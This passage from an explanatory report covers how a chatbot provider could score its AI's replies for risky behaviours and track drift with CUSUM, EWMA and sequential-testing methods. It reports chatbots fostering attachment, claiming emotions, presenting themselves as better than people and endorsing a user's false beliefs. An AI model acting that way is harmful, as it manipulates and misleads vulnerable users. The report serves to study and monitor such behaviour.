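A provider can use the AI's replies to measure whether the chatbot responds to a user's need. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, people with more symptoms sought support about twice as often as those with fewer, but ChatGPT recommended a professional at almost the same rate in both groups' health conversations (16.9% and 16.0%).

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose scoring the AI's replies, not the user. They argue that harm depends on circumstances a provider cannot see, so software should not try to infer it from a chat. Replies are visible and the developer controls them, and scoring them reduces the need to label users' sensitive messages. The paper defines eight behaviors that could plausibly lead to harm and that a judge can recognize in a single reply.

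| Risk factor | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Professing inner experience or a wish to keep existing | Discussing consciousness as a topic |
| Claiming human experience | Recalling a childhood or family of its own | Clearly framed stories |
| Claiming a body | "I am sitting next to you" | Describing its hardware |
| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
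| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because the AI would be lonely | Offering to continue later |
| Encouraging replacement of people | Presenting AI as better than friends, family or professionals | Presenting AI as a complement to them |
| Promising unconditional agreement | "I will always back you up" | Supporting one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Helping the user to track someone secretly | General privacy advice |

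To get training data, the researchers had language models write prompts designed to provoke each behavior and collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots. A judge model labeled each reply three times for every factor, and the researchers kept the majority label. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 final labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels on 644 replies and agreed with 92.4% of them; agreement ranged from 83.1% to 98.9% by factor. Because only one person checked the labels, we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

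The best detector worked in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute picked out likely cases, and the judge model then examined only those. On replies set aside for testing, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of the real cases, averaged over the eight factors. When the judge examined every reply, the figures were 80% and 78%. The two-stage detector needed 73% fewer calls to the judge, and 97% fewer on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. This makes it much more practical for a company with millions of users. All the detectors were weakest on claims of emotion.

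Results on real conversations were mixed. The researchers tried the detector on chatbot replies from *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark built from the logs of people who had experienced delusions. A human check of a small public sample found that 97% of the flags were correct. On conversations with the companion app Replika, an estimated 76% were correct, with wide uncertainty. Role-play was a particular problem in the Replika conversations. The judge model on its own flagged 27% of replies for claiming a body, but most of these contained stage directions between asterisks, so it may have mistaken fiction for a literal claim.

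The detector flagged 14.9% of replies in a larger set from DelusionEval and 1.5% in WildChat. The WildChat figure is puzzling because Akpinar and colleagues report that the judge alone flagged only 0.4% of those replies, and the two-stage detector is supposed to flag only replies that the judge also flags. Whichever figure is right, the behaviors were far more common in the conversations that had gone badly.

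Flags also clustered. After a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average one to do the same. Akpinar and colleagues say this clustering supports monitoring over time, but it would also appear if some conversations had many flags throughout and others had none, so it isn't evidence that the behavior builds up.

None of the eight factors covers endorsing a false belief, which is a large gap. ChatGPT could have told Allan Brooks every day that his discoveries would change the world without matching any of the definitions. Akpinar and colleagues present the list as incomplete. A provider could add a code for delusions, although Moore and colleagues' kappa for that code was only 0.49.

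The paper also warns against using detections to judge specific users or conversations, because a detection is not evidence that anyone has been harmed. Taken strictly, this warning rules out an alarm about one person. A provider could still track how its AI treats each user and respond to an alarm by correcting the AI, without concluding anything about the user's mental state.

### What a score can miss

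Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Even perfect agreement between raters doesn't establish it. A judge and a human reader can agree that a conversation contains no mention of loneliness even though the user is lonely. Mitchell and colleagues write that, for psychological markers in general, a user's silence about a symptom does not show that the symptom is absent. They regard questionnaire scores estimated from text as, at best, weak approximations that hold only in a particular context.

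They also warn that many markers come from research with a Western bias. Even within one country, a marker can fail to transfer. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) found that frequent use of "I" went with depression in White but not Black people, according to the summary in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*. A monitor that relied on this marker would tend to miss depression in Black users.

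De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the finding may reflect how people post on Facebook, where the data came from, more than how Black people express depression. People hide distress in public, especially if they expect prejudice, and may be more open with a chatbot. This is plausible, but the private ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied can't confirm or rule it out, because only 12 of the people with moderate or worse symptoms were Black. A provider would need to test its scores separately in each group, against a measure that isn't based on text.

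### From messages to a session score

Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive for a feature if any message in it was positive, then calculated the share of each user's conversations that were positive. They note that this rule makes false positives more likely in long conversations. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of one another, a 10-message conversation has a 10% chance of a false positive and a 100-message conversation has a 63% chance. A user whose conversations got longer would therefore appear to be getting worse, even if nothing else had changed.

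Scoring each session by the share of messages flagged avoids this problem. If the judge flags 6 of the AI's 40 replies on March 3, the session's score is 0.15. The provider should also store the number of replies, since one flag in a two-reply session gives a score of 0.5 but means very little. The "any message" rule is still right for suicidal intent, because a single message can be an emergency.

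A provider needs to score the user's behavior and the AI's separately. In Phang and colleagues' trial, the AI showed more emotional behavior with a more engaging voice than with a neutral one, but users did not clearly do the same. A combined score would have made that difference hard to see.

Errors by the judge also make real changes look smaller. On Moore and colleagues' randomly drawn messages, the judge caught 76% of real cases and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest. With those error rates, if a behavior doubled from 10% to 20% of messages, its score would rise by only about a third, from about 18% to about 25%.

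### Compared with whom?

A score of 0.25 means little until the provider compares it with a baseline. The baseline can be the average and spread of scores across many users (a population baseline) or across one user's earlier sessions (a personal baseline).

The population and personal baselines can give opposite results. Suppose dependence scores across all users average 3 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Maria scores 7 this week, two standard deviations above the population average, but her earlier sessions also averaged 7, so she is at her usual level. Tom scores 3, which is the population average, but his earlier sessions averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so he is four standard deviations above his usual level.

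Only the personal baseline detects Tom's drift. But Maria may have become dependent before monitoring began. If so, her personal baseline already includes that dependence and will never reveal it. A provider therefore needs both baselines, and should treat Maria's result as a sign of a high level, not of drift.

New users have no personal baseline yet. A standard compromise is to start with the population average and give the user's own average more weight as sessions accumulate:

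baseline = w × personal average + (1 − w) × population average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of sessions so far, and k is the variance of one person's sessions divided by the variance between different people's long-run averages. If the two variances are equal, k is 1, and after four sessions the user's own average has a weight of 80%.

The provider also has to stop updating the baseline at some point. Suppose a user's score rises by 0.1 a week and the provider always compares it with the average of the previous eight weeks. The gap stays at 0.45, which looks like noise, even though the score rises by 5.2 points over a year. Comparing each session with a fixed early period makes the rise visible, as long as the provider rescores that period whenever it changes the judge model.

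## How can weak signals from one user be added up over time?

With a fixed baseline, a provider can standardize each session's score by subtracting the user's baseline average and dividing by the baseline standard deviation. A standardized score, or z, of 1 is one standard deviation above that user's usual level, which is unremarkable in a single session. A plain sum of many z scores can move far from zero by chance, even when nothing has changed. If sessions are independent, the sum's standard deviation after 100 sessions is 10, so a total of 8 or 12 would be very weak evidence of change.

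Factories had the same problem with machines that slipped slightly out of adjustment, and statisticians developed better ways to add up the evidence. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes using these methods on AI systems. The provider would reduce each interaction to a score, combine the scores into a running statistic, and raise an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. The article contains no experiments, but the underlying mathematics is decades old.

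### A test that ends

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), compares two hypotheses as data come in. Here they would be that the user's scores still average 0, and that they now average some higher value δ. For each session, the provider calculates how many times more likely the score is with drift than without it, and takes the logarithm. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this log-likelihood ratio is

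δ × (z − δ/2)

For a drift of one standard deviation, δ is 1 and the formula becomes z − 0.5. A score of 0.5 is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it adds nothing. A score of 1 is 1.65 times as likely with drift as without it and adds 0.5, while a score of 0 subtracts 0.5. The likelihood ratios of independent sessions multiply, so their logarithms add, and the provider only has to keep a running total.

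The total has an upper threshold, at which the test ends in "drift", and a lower one, at which it ends in "no drift". Between them, the provider waits for another session. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, gives Wald's approximate thresholds:

upper = ln((1 − β) / α), lower = ln(β / (1 − α))

Here α is the chance of wrongly finding drift and β is the chance of missing it. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the thresholds are 2.89 and −2.25.

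The review *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes a 1948 proof that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes independent observations.

However, this test rarely fits a provider's problem. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald wanted a rule for accumulating cases until the evidence was strong enough "to decide between 2 possible courses of action". An inspector can use such a rule to accept or reject a batch of goods because the batch stays the same during the inspection. A user, however, may be fine for 20 sessions and then begin to drift. Without drift, the total falls by 0.5 per session on average, so the test will usually have ended in "no drift" after about five sessions, well before the drift begins.

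Removing the lower threshold doesn't help much, because the provider would then take longer to notice a decline in users who had been well for longer. After 40 uneventful sessions, the total would be around −20. If the user then drifted by one standard deviation, the total would rise by only 0.5 per session and would need about 46 sessions to reach 2.89.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page solved this problem by not letting the total fall below zero. His method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

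S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

S_t is the sum after session t, S_(t−1) is the sum after the previous session, and z_t is the new standardized score. The sum starts at zero, and the provider raises an alarm when it reaches the threshold h. An allowance, k, is subtracted at every session so that the sum tends to fall when there is no drift. The sum keeps growing only if scores average more than k.

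Bourazas (2026) explains in the course slides *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half of δ, the shift the provider wants to detect. This follows from the formula for Wald's test, in which a score halfway between 0 and δ is equally likely with and without drift.

Resetting the sum to zero also means the provider doesn't need to know when drift began. Bartroff and Tartakovsky show that the CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios is the largest total the provider could get by trying every possible starting session. Good sessions in March therefore don't count against evidence of drift that starts in June.

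### Nine unremarkable sessions

Suppose Tom from the earlier example, whose dependence scores averaged 1 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, drifts more gently this time. The provider uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Session | z | z − k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
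| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

The first session would take the sum to −0.3, so it stays at zero. The sum then grows with every session and passes 5 at session nine. No score reaches 2, and Tom's highest raw score is 1.8 out of 10, well below the population average of 3. The alarm comes from eight consecutive sessions that were each a little high.

The CUSUM also roughly dates the start of the drift to the session after the sum was last at zero, which for Tom is session two. His average since then is k plus the sum divided by the number of sessions, or 0.5 + 5.8/8 = 1.2 standard deviations above his baseline. A provider could check whether that date coincides with a new model or a change to the memory feature.

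The estimated date of a change can be well off, though. The online textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through simulated data in which the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth observation. The CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth. But chance had lifted the sum above zero at the second observation, and it stayed above zero from then on, so the rule dates the change six observations too early. Including those early observations lowers the estimated rise to 1.0 standard deviations.

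### How long until an alarm

Average run length is the mean number of sessions until an alarm. It should be long when there is no drift, because every alarm is then false, and short when there is. The software company SAS publishes a table of average run lengths for charts that detect only increases. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average is 931 sessions without drift, 142 after a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, 38 after a shift of half a standard deviation, and 10.4 after a shift of one standard deviation.

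Raising the threshold h makes false alarms much rarer and, for a shift of one standard deviation, delays a correct alarm only slightly. With h = 4, the average number of sessions before an alarm is 335 without drift and 8.4 after such a shift. With h = 6, the averages are 2,553 and 12.4. Each extra unit of h therefore makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and adds about two sessions to the delay. The delay grows more for smaller shifts. Raising h from 5 to 6 adds 13 sessions for a shift of half a standard deviation and 109 for a quarter.

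The allowance k determines which shifts the chart detects quickly. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the chart takes an average of 29 sessions to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and 84 to detect a quarter. Without drift, it raises a false alarm after 737 sessions on average, so part of the gain in speed comes from accepting more false alarms. A small k is still usually better for gradual drift, because a larger one mainly helps with shifts that are easy to see anyway.

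Even with an average run length of 931 sessions, a user can get a false alarm much earlier, because run lengths vary widely. In figures that Knoth (2024) reproduces in *Statistical Process Control*, a software package manual, a chart with h = 3 has an average run length of about 118 sessions without drift, but half of its false alarms come within 82 sessions and one in twenty within nine. With h = 5, roughly 5% of users who have a session every week would get a false alarm in the first year, or about 50,000 for every million such users.

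Adding charts also shortens the average run. A second chart for decreases, such as fewer mentions of friends, would cut it from 931 to 465. Five independent charts with the same settings would cut it to about 186.

SAS also warns against designing a CUSUM from the error rates of Wald's test, because a CUSUM has no region in which it accepts "no drift" and stops. It will therefore eventually raise a false alarm for anyone who keeps using the chatbot. A provider that wants to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm needs a different kind of measure, such as an e-process.

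### What the optimality proofs cover

The CUSUM is optimal in the sense that it has the smallest worst-case average detection delay among all monitoring rules whose average run length without drift is at least some number γ. The worst case is drift that starts at the least convenient session, after the least convenient history of scores. For the CUSUM, this is when the sum is at zero as the drift begins. Bartroff and Tartakovsky trace the result to Gary Lorden, who used this criterion in 1971 and proved that the ratio between the CUSUM's worst-case delay and the best achievable one approaches 1 as γ grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, as long as h is set so that the average run length without drift equals γ.

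Lorden's work also shows what the delay depends on. For a large γ it is approximately

ln(γ) / (δ²/2)

A higher threshold adds little delay because of the logarithm. Small drifts take long to find because the drift is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the delay, even if the provider adjusts k to suit the smaller drift.

Bourazas states the result more loosely, saying that the CUSUM has the shortest average run length after a shift among all charts with the same run length without one. This can't be right if drift is present from the first session, because a simple modification detects it sooner. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a "headstart", in which the sum begins at h/2 instead of zero. On a chart that looks for changes in both directions, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the run length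 without drift falls only from 465 to 430. A slightly higher h would restore the 465 and delay detection by well under one observation. The headstart doesn't contradict Moustakides, since it helps only at the beginning, and the sum can still be at zero when later drift starts.

A headstart would be useful after an alarm. A provider that has responded, for example by clearing the chatbot's memory of a user, will want to know quickly whether the problem has continued.

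The proofs also assume that the provider knows the distribution of scores before and after the change, but the distribution after the change is usually a guess. Lorden's solution was to search over possible sizes of the shift as well as possible starting dates, which remains nearly optimal for large γ but takes more computation. Running two charts with different values of k is a simpler compromise, but it produces more false alarms unless the provider raises the charts' thresholds.

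Lorden's worst case is also deliberately pessimistic. Moshe Pollak's less pessimistic criterion averages over the scores before the change instead of assuming the worst ones. According to the tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), the CUSUM is nearly optimal by that standard too when false alarms are rare. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe an alternative, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for all possible starting dates instead of using only the date with the strongest evidence. It detects late changes faster than the CUSUM but early changes more slowly, which slightly favors it for people who have used a chatbot without trouble for years.

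A more serious limitation is that the classical theory assumes the change lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the theory's criteria may not suit temporary changes when an alarm raised after the change ends is too late to be useful. If a manic episode raises a user's scores by one standard deviation for eight sessions, a chart that takes ten sessions on average to detect such a shift will often raise its alarm after the episode is over, or not at all.

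### Moving averages

The main alternative is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which gives recent sessions more weight than old ones:

M_t = λ × z_t + (1 − λ) × M_(t−1)

With λ = 0.2, the newest session has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. The provider raises an alarm when the weighted average moves too far from zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* chooses a limit that gives the same run length as a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 when there is no drift. For standardized scores, this limit settles at about 0.98. Tom's average would reach 1.00 at session eight, one session before the CUSUM alarm.

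The chapter also compares both methods with the simplest rule, which flags any single observation more than three standard deviations from the baseline. The table shows average run lengths for charts that detect changes in either direction.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single observations | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
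| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and EWMA perform almost identically. Both detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-observation rule, which also produces more false alarms. The single-observation rule does better only for very large shifts. Bourazas shows that it is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, so it is best suited to a sudden jump of six standard deviations. Factories often run a single-observation rule alongside a CUSUM, and a provider would have even better reason to run both, since one very bad session may need a response that night.

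A reviewer can read an EWMA directly as the user's recent level, but good sessions can hide a later decline. If a happy month takes the average down to −0.9 and the user then drifts upwards by one standard deviation, the average needs about three more sessions to reach any given level than it would from zero. A happy month doesn't cause this delay in a CUSUM, because it leaves the sum at zero.

### A slope instead of a step

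The run lengths above apply when scores jump to a new level and stay there. Gradual drift is more like a slope, and Knoth's manual reproduces published run lengths for that case. For CUSUM charts that average about 1,730 sessions before a false alarm when there is no drift, a rise of 0.01 standard deviations per session takes 62 sessions to detect with k = 0.5, by which time the user's level has risen by about 0.6 standard deviations. A rise ten times slower takes 275 sessions to detect, and the level has then risen by less than 0.3 standard deviations.

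So a CUSUM detects slower drift when behavior has changed less, but after much more time. Spending 275 sessions at a barely raised level may be acceptable if the danger is reaching a high level of dependence, but it is not if the danger is the time spent in a mildly unhealthy relationship.

For these slow rises, tuning matters more than the type of chart. The CUSUM takes 231 sessions to detect the slower rise with k = 0.25 and 317 with k = 0.75. An EWMA with a very small λ (about 0.035) takes 215. When scores rise by 0.1 per session, all of these charts take 14 to 16 sessions. In another set of results in the manual, a single-observation rule takes 96 sessions to detect a rise of 0.01 per session, and an EWMA with λ = 0.133 takes 54.

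A provider can also build the slope into the test. If the average rises by b each session, the expected score in the j-th session of drift is b × j, and that session's log-likelihood ratio is

b × j × z − (b × j)² / 2

Later sessions count for more because the two hypotheses differ most there. But how much a session counts now depends on when the drift started, so the provider can no longer use Page's single running sum and has to keep a separate total for every possible starting date.

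This may gain little with a record as short as Tom's nine sessions. A slope of 0.2 per session starting at session one gives a total of 5.8, and so does a sudden step of one standard deviation at session two. The two explanations fit his scores equally well, and telling them apart would take a longer record. The difference still affects how the provider should read the date. With a drift of 0.01 per session, a user's average score doesn't pass a k of 0.5 until session 50, so the sum may still be returning to zero long after the drift began.

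### How a moving baseline absorbs drift

All of these methods measure distance from a baseline, and they fail if the baseline moves along with the user. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes two options for groups of AI agents: fixed limits set during an initial period, and adaptive limits calculated from a moving window of recent observations. It recommends adaptive limits for systems with "natural drift". Xie also notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or face changing inputs.

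Adaptive limits are reasonable if the drift is a nuisance and the provider is looking for sudden faults. Here the drift is what the provider is looking for, and a moving baseline hides it by keeping the gap constant, as in the earlier example of a score that rose by 0.1 a week. For a rise of b per session and a baseline averaged over the last w sessions, the average gap is

b × (w + 1) / 2

If the baseline is the average of the previous eight sessions and a user's score rises by 0.01 standard deviations per session, each new score will average only 0.045 standard deviations above the baseline. This is far below a k of 0.5, so the sum has no tendency to rise. With a fixed baseline, the chart with k = 0.5 described above would detect the same rise in about 62 sessions.

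The eight-session baseline also hides a sudden step. Suppose scores rise by one standard deviation and stay there. The first new score exceeds the baseline by 1, the next by 7/8, then 6/8, and so on down to zero as new scores replace the old ones in the baseline. After subtracting k, the step adds an average of only 1.25 to the sum before the gap becomes too small to add more, which is well below the alarm threshold, h, of 5.

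The provider has to estimate a fixed baseline from a limited number of sessions. With 16 independent sessions, the estimated average will typically be off by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that much, a user who hasn't changed always seems to score above baseline, and the average run length before a false alarm falls from 931 sessions to 142. If it is too high by the same amount, a true drift of one standard deviation looks like 0.75 and takes 17 sessions to detect instead of 10. A longer baseline period reduces these errors but leaves more time for drift to begin before monitoring does.

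People also change for good reasons, and someone who has happily used a chatbot for three years shouldn't be compared with their first month forever. One compromise is to compare today's session with a delayed baseline, such as a 30-session window that ended 180 sessions ago. A rise of 0.01 standard deviations per session would then produce a gap of nearly two standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Drift older than the delay would still gradually become part of the baseline, so the provider could also keep the original baseline and replace it only after someone has looked at why the user's scores changed.

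### Sessions that resemble their neighbors

The published run lengths assume that sessions are independent, but real sessions are correlated. Bourazas gives an example in which half of each observation's deviation from the baseline carries over to the next. A CUSUM designed to run for an average of 200 observations before a false alarm then raises one after an average of 38. A single bad week can push the sum upwards because its sessions contain much the same information.

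The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. This restores the false alarm rate but slows detection. If half of each deviation carries over, the model predicts a high score after a high score, so a lasting rise of one standard deviation in the scores raises most of the errors by only 0.58 of the errors' own standard deviation. By the SAS table, a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would need between 17 and 38 sessions to detect that, instead of 10.

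*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts the statistician T. L. Lai's 1998 proof that a CUSUM remains nearly optimal for many kinds of dependent data when false alarms are rare. But its log-likelihood ratios have to come from a correct model of how each score depends on earlier ones, which a provider would have to estimate from real users' data.

Greater variability can also cause an alarm without any rise in the average. In another of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation of the scores cuts the average run length from 200 observations to about 15. A user whose moods have become more extreme may well deserve attention, but it would be wrong to read the alarm as a rise in that user's average.

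### Counting sessions or counting days

A factory takes measurements at regular intervals, but a chatbot user may have five sessions on Monday and none until the following month. If the provider updates the sum after every session, the same settings will produce alarms at very different rates for frequent and occasional users. Someone with five sessions a day would trigger a false alarm about every six months, and someone with one a week about every 18 years. After a drift of one standard deviation, the alarm would take about two days for the first person and ten weeks for the second.

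Counting by session also makes the observations more dependent, because sessions on the same day tend to share a mood and a subject. If a user has five sessions on one bad day, each with a z of 1.5, each session adds 1 to the sum. The sum reaches 5 and triggers an alarm for gradual drift after a single day.

Using one average score per day avoids this. For the person with five sessions a day, false alarms would then come about every two and a half years. Detection would be only slightly slower. If the five sessions were independent, averaging them would cut the noise by more than half, so the chart would still detect the same drift in three or four days, compared with two when each session is scored separately. Daily averages are therefore better for heavy users, who are also likely to be the provider's main concern. For someone who chats once a week, the choice makes almost no difference.

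Averages hide how much evidence each score contains, and a CUSUM on counts handles this better. Suppose the judge model normally flags 10% of the AI's replies and the provider wants to detect a rise to 20%. Bourazas's formula for counts gives an allowance of about 14.5% of the replies, so each session adds the number of flagged replies minus 0.145 times the total. The earlier example of 6 flags in 40 replies adds 0.2. A session with one flag in two replies adds 0.7, whereas its raw score of 0.5 would have looked alarming. The formula treats replies as independent, so clusters of flags would still make it too sensitive.

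The number of sessions can also be a signal. The same slides give a formula for events that occur at random times. For detecting a rise from 5 sessions a week to 10, it gives a weekly allowance of 7.2, so a week with 9 sessions adds 1.8 to the sum, and a quiet week lowers the sum towards zero. A provider that only averaged the scores within each day, ignoring the number of sessions, would miss a user whose conversations had stayed the same but now filled every evening.

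The standard formulas don't cover how to treat a user's sum after a long absence. Suppose the sum is 4.8 in June, the user stops chatting for three months, and the first session in September has a z of 0.8. The sum becomes 5.1 and the provider gets an alarm, almost entirely because of sessions before the break. Resetting the sum after every long gap would prevent this, but would also erase the evidence about someone who disappears for a few weeks during each crisis and then returns.

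A middle course is to let old evidence fade with time. In an EWMA updated daily with λ = 0.2, the provider could multiply the old average by 0.8 for each day without a session. Only about 11% of it would remain after ten days, so a λ chosen for daily users would discard far too much evidence about someone who chats twice a month. A CUSUM could fade in the same way. The published run lengths would no longer apply after any such change, so the provider would have to find new thresholds by simulation, using the gaps between its own users' sessions.

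## How can groups of users be checked repeatedly without raising the error rate?

A CUSUM tracks one user at a time. To test a new feature, such as memory across sessions, a provider can instead give it to a random half of new users and compare them with the rest. The provider might follow each user for eight weeks and then record only whether the user's dependence score has risen by more than an amount set before the test.

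Of the first 2,000 users in each group to finish, 242 with memory and 200 without it show such a rise. Zhang, in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, gives the usual test for comparing two proportions:

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of users with a rise in the two groups, p is the share in both groups combined, and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. This z measures the difference between groups rather than one session's score. If memory has no effect, z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance 5% of the time. In the example, z is 2.1, which would be significant at the 5% level if the provider looked only once.

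### Why repeated looks mislead

The provider will want to check the data repeatedly, because more users finish every month and, if memory is doing harm, the provider should find out early. But each interim look, meaning an analysis made while data are still coming in, is another opportunity for z to exceed 1.96 by chance.

The University of Washington lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* list how often a provider would wrongly find a difference if it stopped the first time z passed 1.96. The rate is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five, and 24.8% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

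Five unrelated tests at the 5% level would give at least one false finding 22.6% of the time. The rate for five looks is lower because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. The fourth look has 80% of the data that the fifth will have, so the two usually give the same result. The rate also depends on how the looks are spaced. A look after 10 users and another after 10,000 share almost no data, so together they give a false finding nearly 10% of the time, compared with 8.3% for two evenly spaced looks.

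Statisticians have known for more than 50 years that repeated testing raises the error rate. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that ten looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time keeps the overall rate at 5%. Software companies can easily make this mistake because their dashboards can update after every visitor. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a false positive rate of 26.1% when an experimenter tests after every observation. In a simulated school trial in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 looks produced false positives 37.6% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end.

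### Two stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary is the value that z must reach at an interim look before the provider acts. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the boundary has to be higher than 1.96 at most of the looks, and there are many ways to set it.

Pocock's boundary, from 1977, is the same at every look. For five equally spaced looks it is 2.413, which amounts to testing at about the 1.6% level each time. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, from 1979, starts very high and falls. At look i of five it is

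4.562 / √i

which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. University of Washington and Zhang give the same constants to within rounding.

Suppose the provider checks the results each time another 2,000 users in each group finish, and the first four checks give z values of 2.1, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6.

| Look | z | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | z × √(look/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.96 (stop) | 2.413 | 4.56 | 0.94 |
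| 2 | 2.5 | 1.96 | 2.413 (stop) | 3.23 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.63 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.28 (stop) | 2.33 |
| 5 | – | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.04 | – |

The uncorrected test stops at the first look, Pocock's at the second and O'Brien–Fleming's at the fourth. All three reach the same conclusion, so the uncorrected test does no harm here. Over many experiments, however, it would also stop about one in seven of those in which the feature had no effect.

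The last column shows why the O'Brien–Fleming boundary has its shape. Multiplying z by the square root of the fraction of data collected gives a running total of the evidence, on a scale where the total at the final look equals z. The O'Brien–Fleming rule stops the test if this total reaches 2.04 at any look. An early look can therefore end the test only if the data collected so far contain as much evidence as the provider would require from the full data set.

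An older, simple rule by Haybittle and Peto requires a z of 3 at every interim look and 1.96 at the last. The sudden drop in the threshold can lead to odd decisions. In the example, a z of 2.0 would be enough to stop at look five, even though 2.6 would not be enough at look four. A constant threshold for the running total avoids this.

Pocock's boundary finds large effects sooner but needs more users if the test runs to the end. According to Zhang, a test that checks the data five times and has a 90% chance of detecting a given effect needs up to 21% more data than a single test if it uses Pocock's boundary, and up to 3% more if it uses O'Brien–Fleming's. If the effect is real, the Pocock test stops after an average of 68% of the single test's data, and the O'Brien–Fleming test after 75%. Researchers in most clinical trials prefer O'Brien–Fleming's more cautious boundary, partly because early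 data are less reliable. According to the University of Washington, Pocock himself recommends against using his boundary.

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a test is more likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. In the example, the difference was 2.1 percentage points at the first look. If the group without memory stays at 10%, a z of 2.6 at the fourth look corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 points.

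### When the looks are not evenly spaced

The boundaries above assume that the provider fixes the number of looks and spaces them evenly. In practice, an advertisement may cause a surge in sign-ups, or a review meeting may move by two weeks. Lan and DeMets solved this problem in 1983 by having the provider decide in advance how much of the permitted error rate, called alpha, it may have used by the time any given fraction of the data is in. At each look, the provider then calculates the boundary that uses exactly the amount available.

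A common choice for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, allows this much by fraction t:

alpha spent = 2 × (1 − Φ(2.2414 / √t))

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The formula allows a total error rate of 2.5%, which is the usual 5% split equally between the two directions.

An example from the University of Washington describes a trial designed to end after 200 deaths. The first look comes at 58 deaths, so t is 0.29. The formula allows a cumulative error rate of only 0.003% at that point, which sets the boundary at 4.00. At the second look, after 110 deaths, the allowance is 0.25% and the boundary is 2.81. At 200 deaths, the full 2.5% is available and the boundary is 1.97. These boundaries are close to O'Brien–Fleming's, but the statistician did not need to know the dates of the looks in advance. A provider studying a rare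 outcome, such as suicidal crises, could also measure t by the number of cases rather than users.

Another formula by Lan and DeMets approximates Pocock's boundary. It uses about 30% of the allowed error rate by the time a fifth of the data has been collected, when the first formula has used almost none.

Alpha spending requires that the timing of the looks not depend on the results, a condition a company could easily break. If a reviewer sees a z of 2.2 at the third look and, worried by it, asks for another analysis next week, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

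### Separate boundaries for harm and benefit

It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when a feature seems harmful than when it seems useful. If memory appears to make users more dependent, waiting for stronger evidence exposes more people to it. A provider loses little by waiting a few more months to advertise that memory appears to reduce loneliness.

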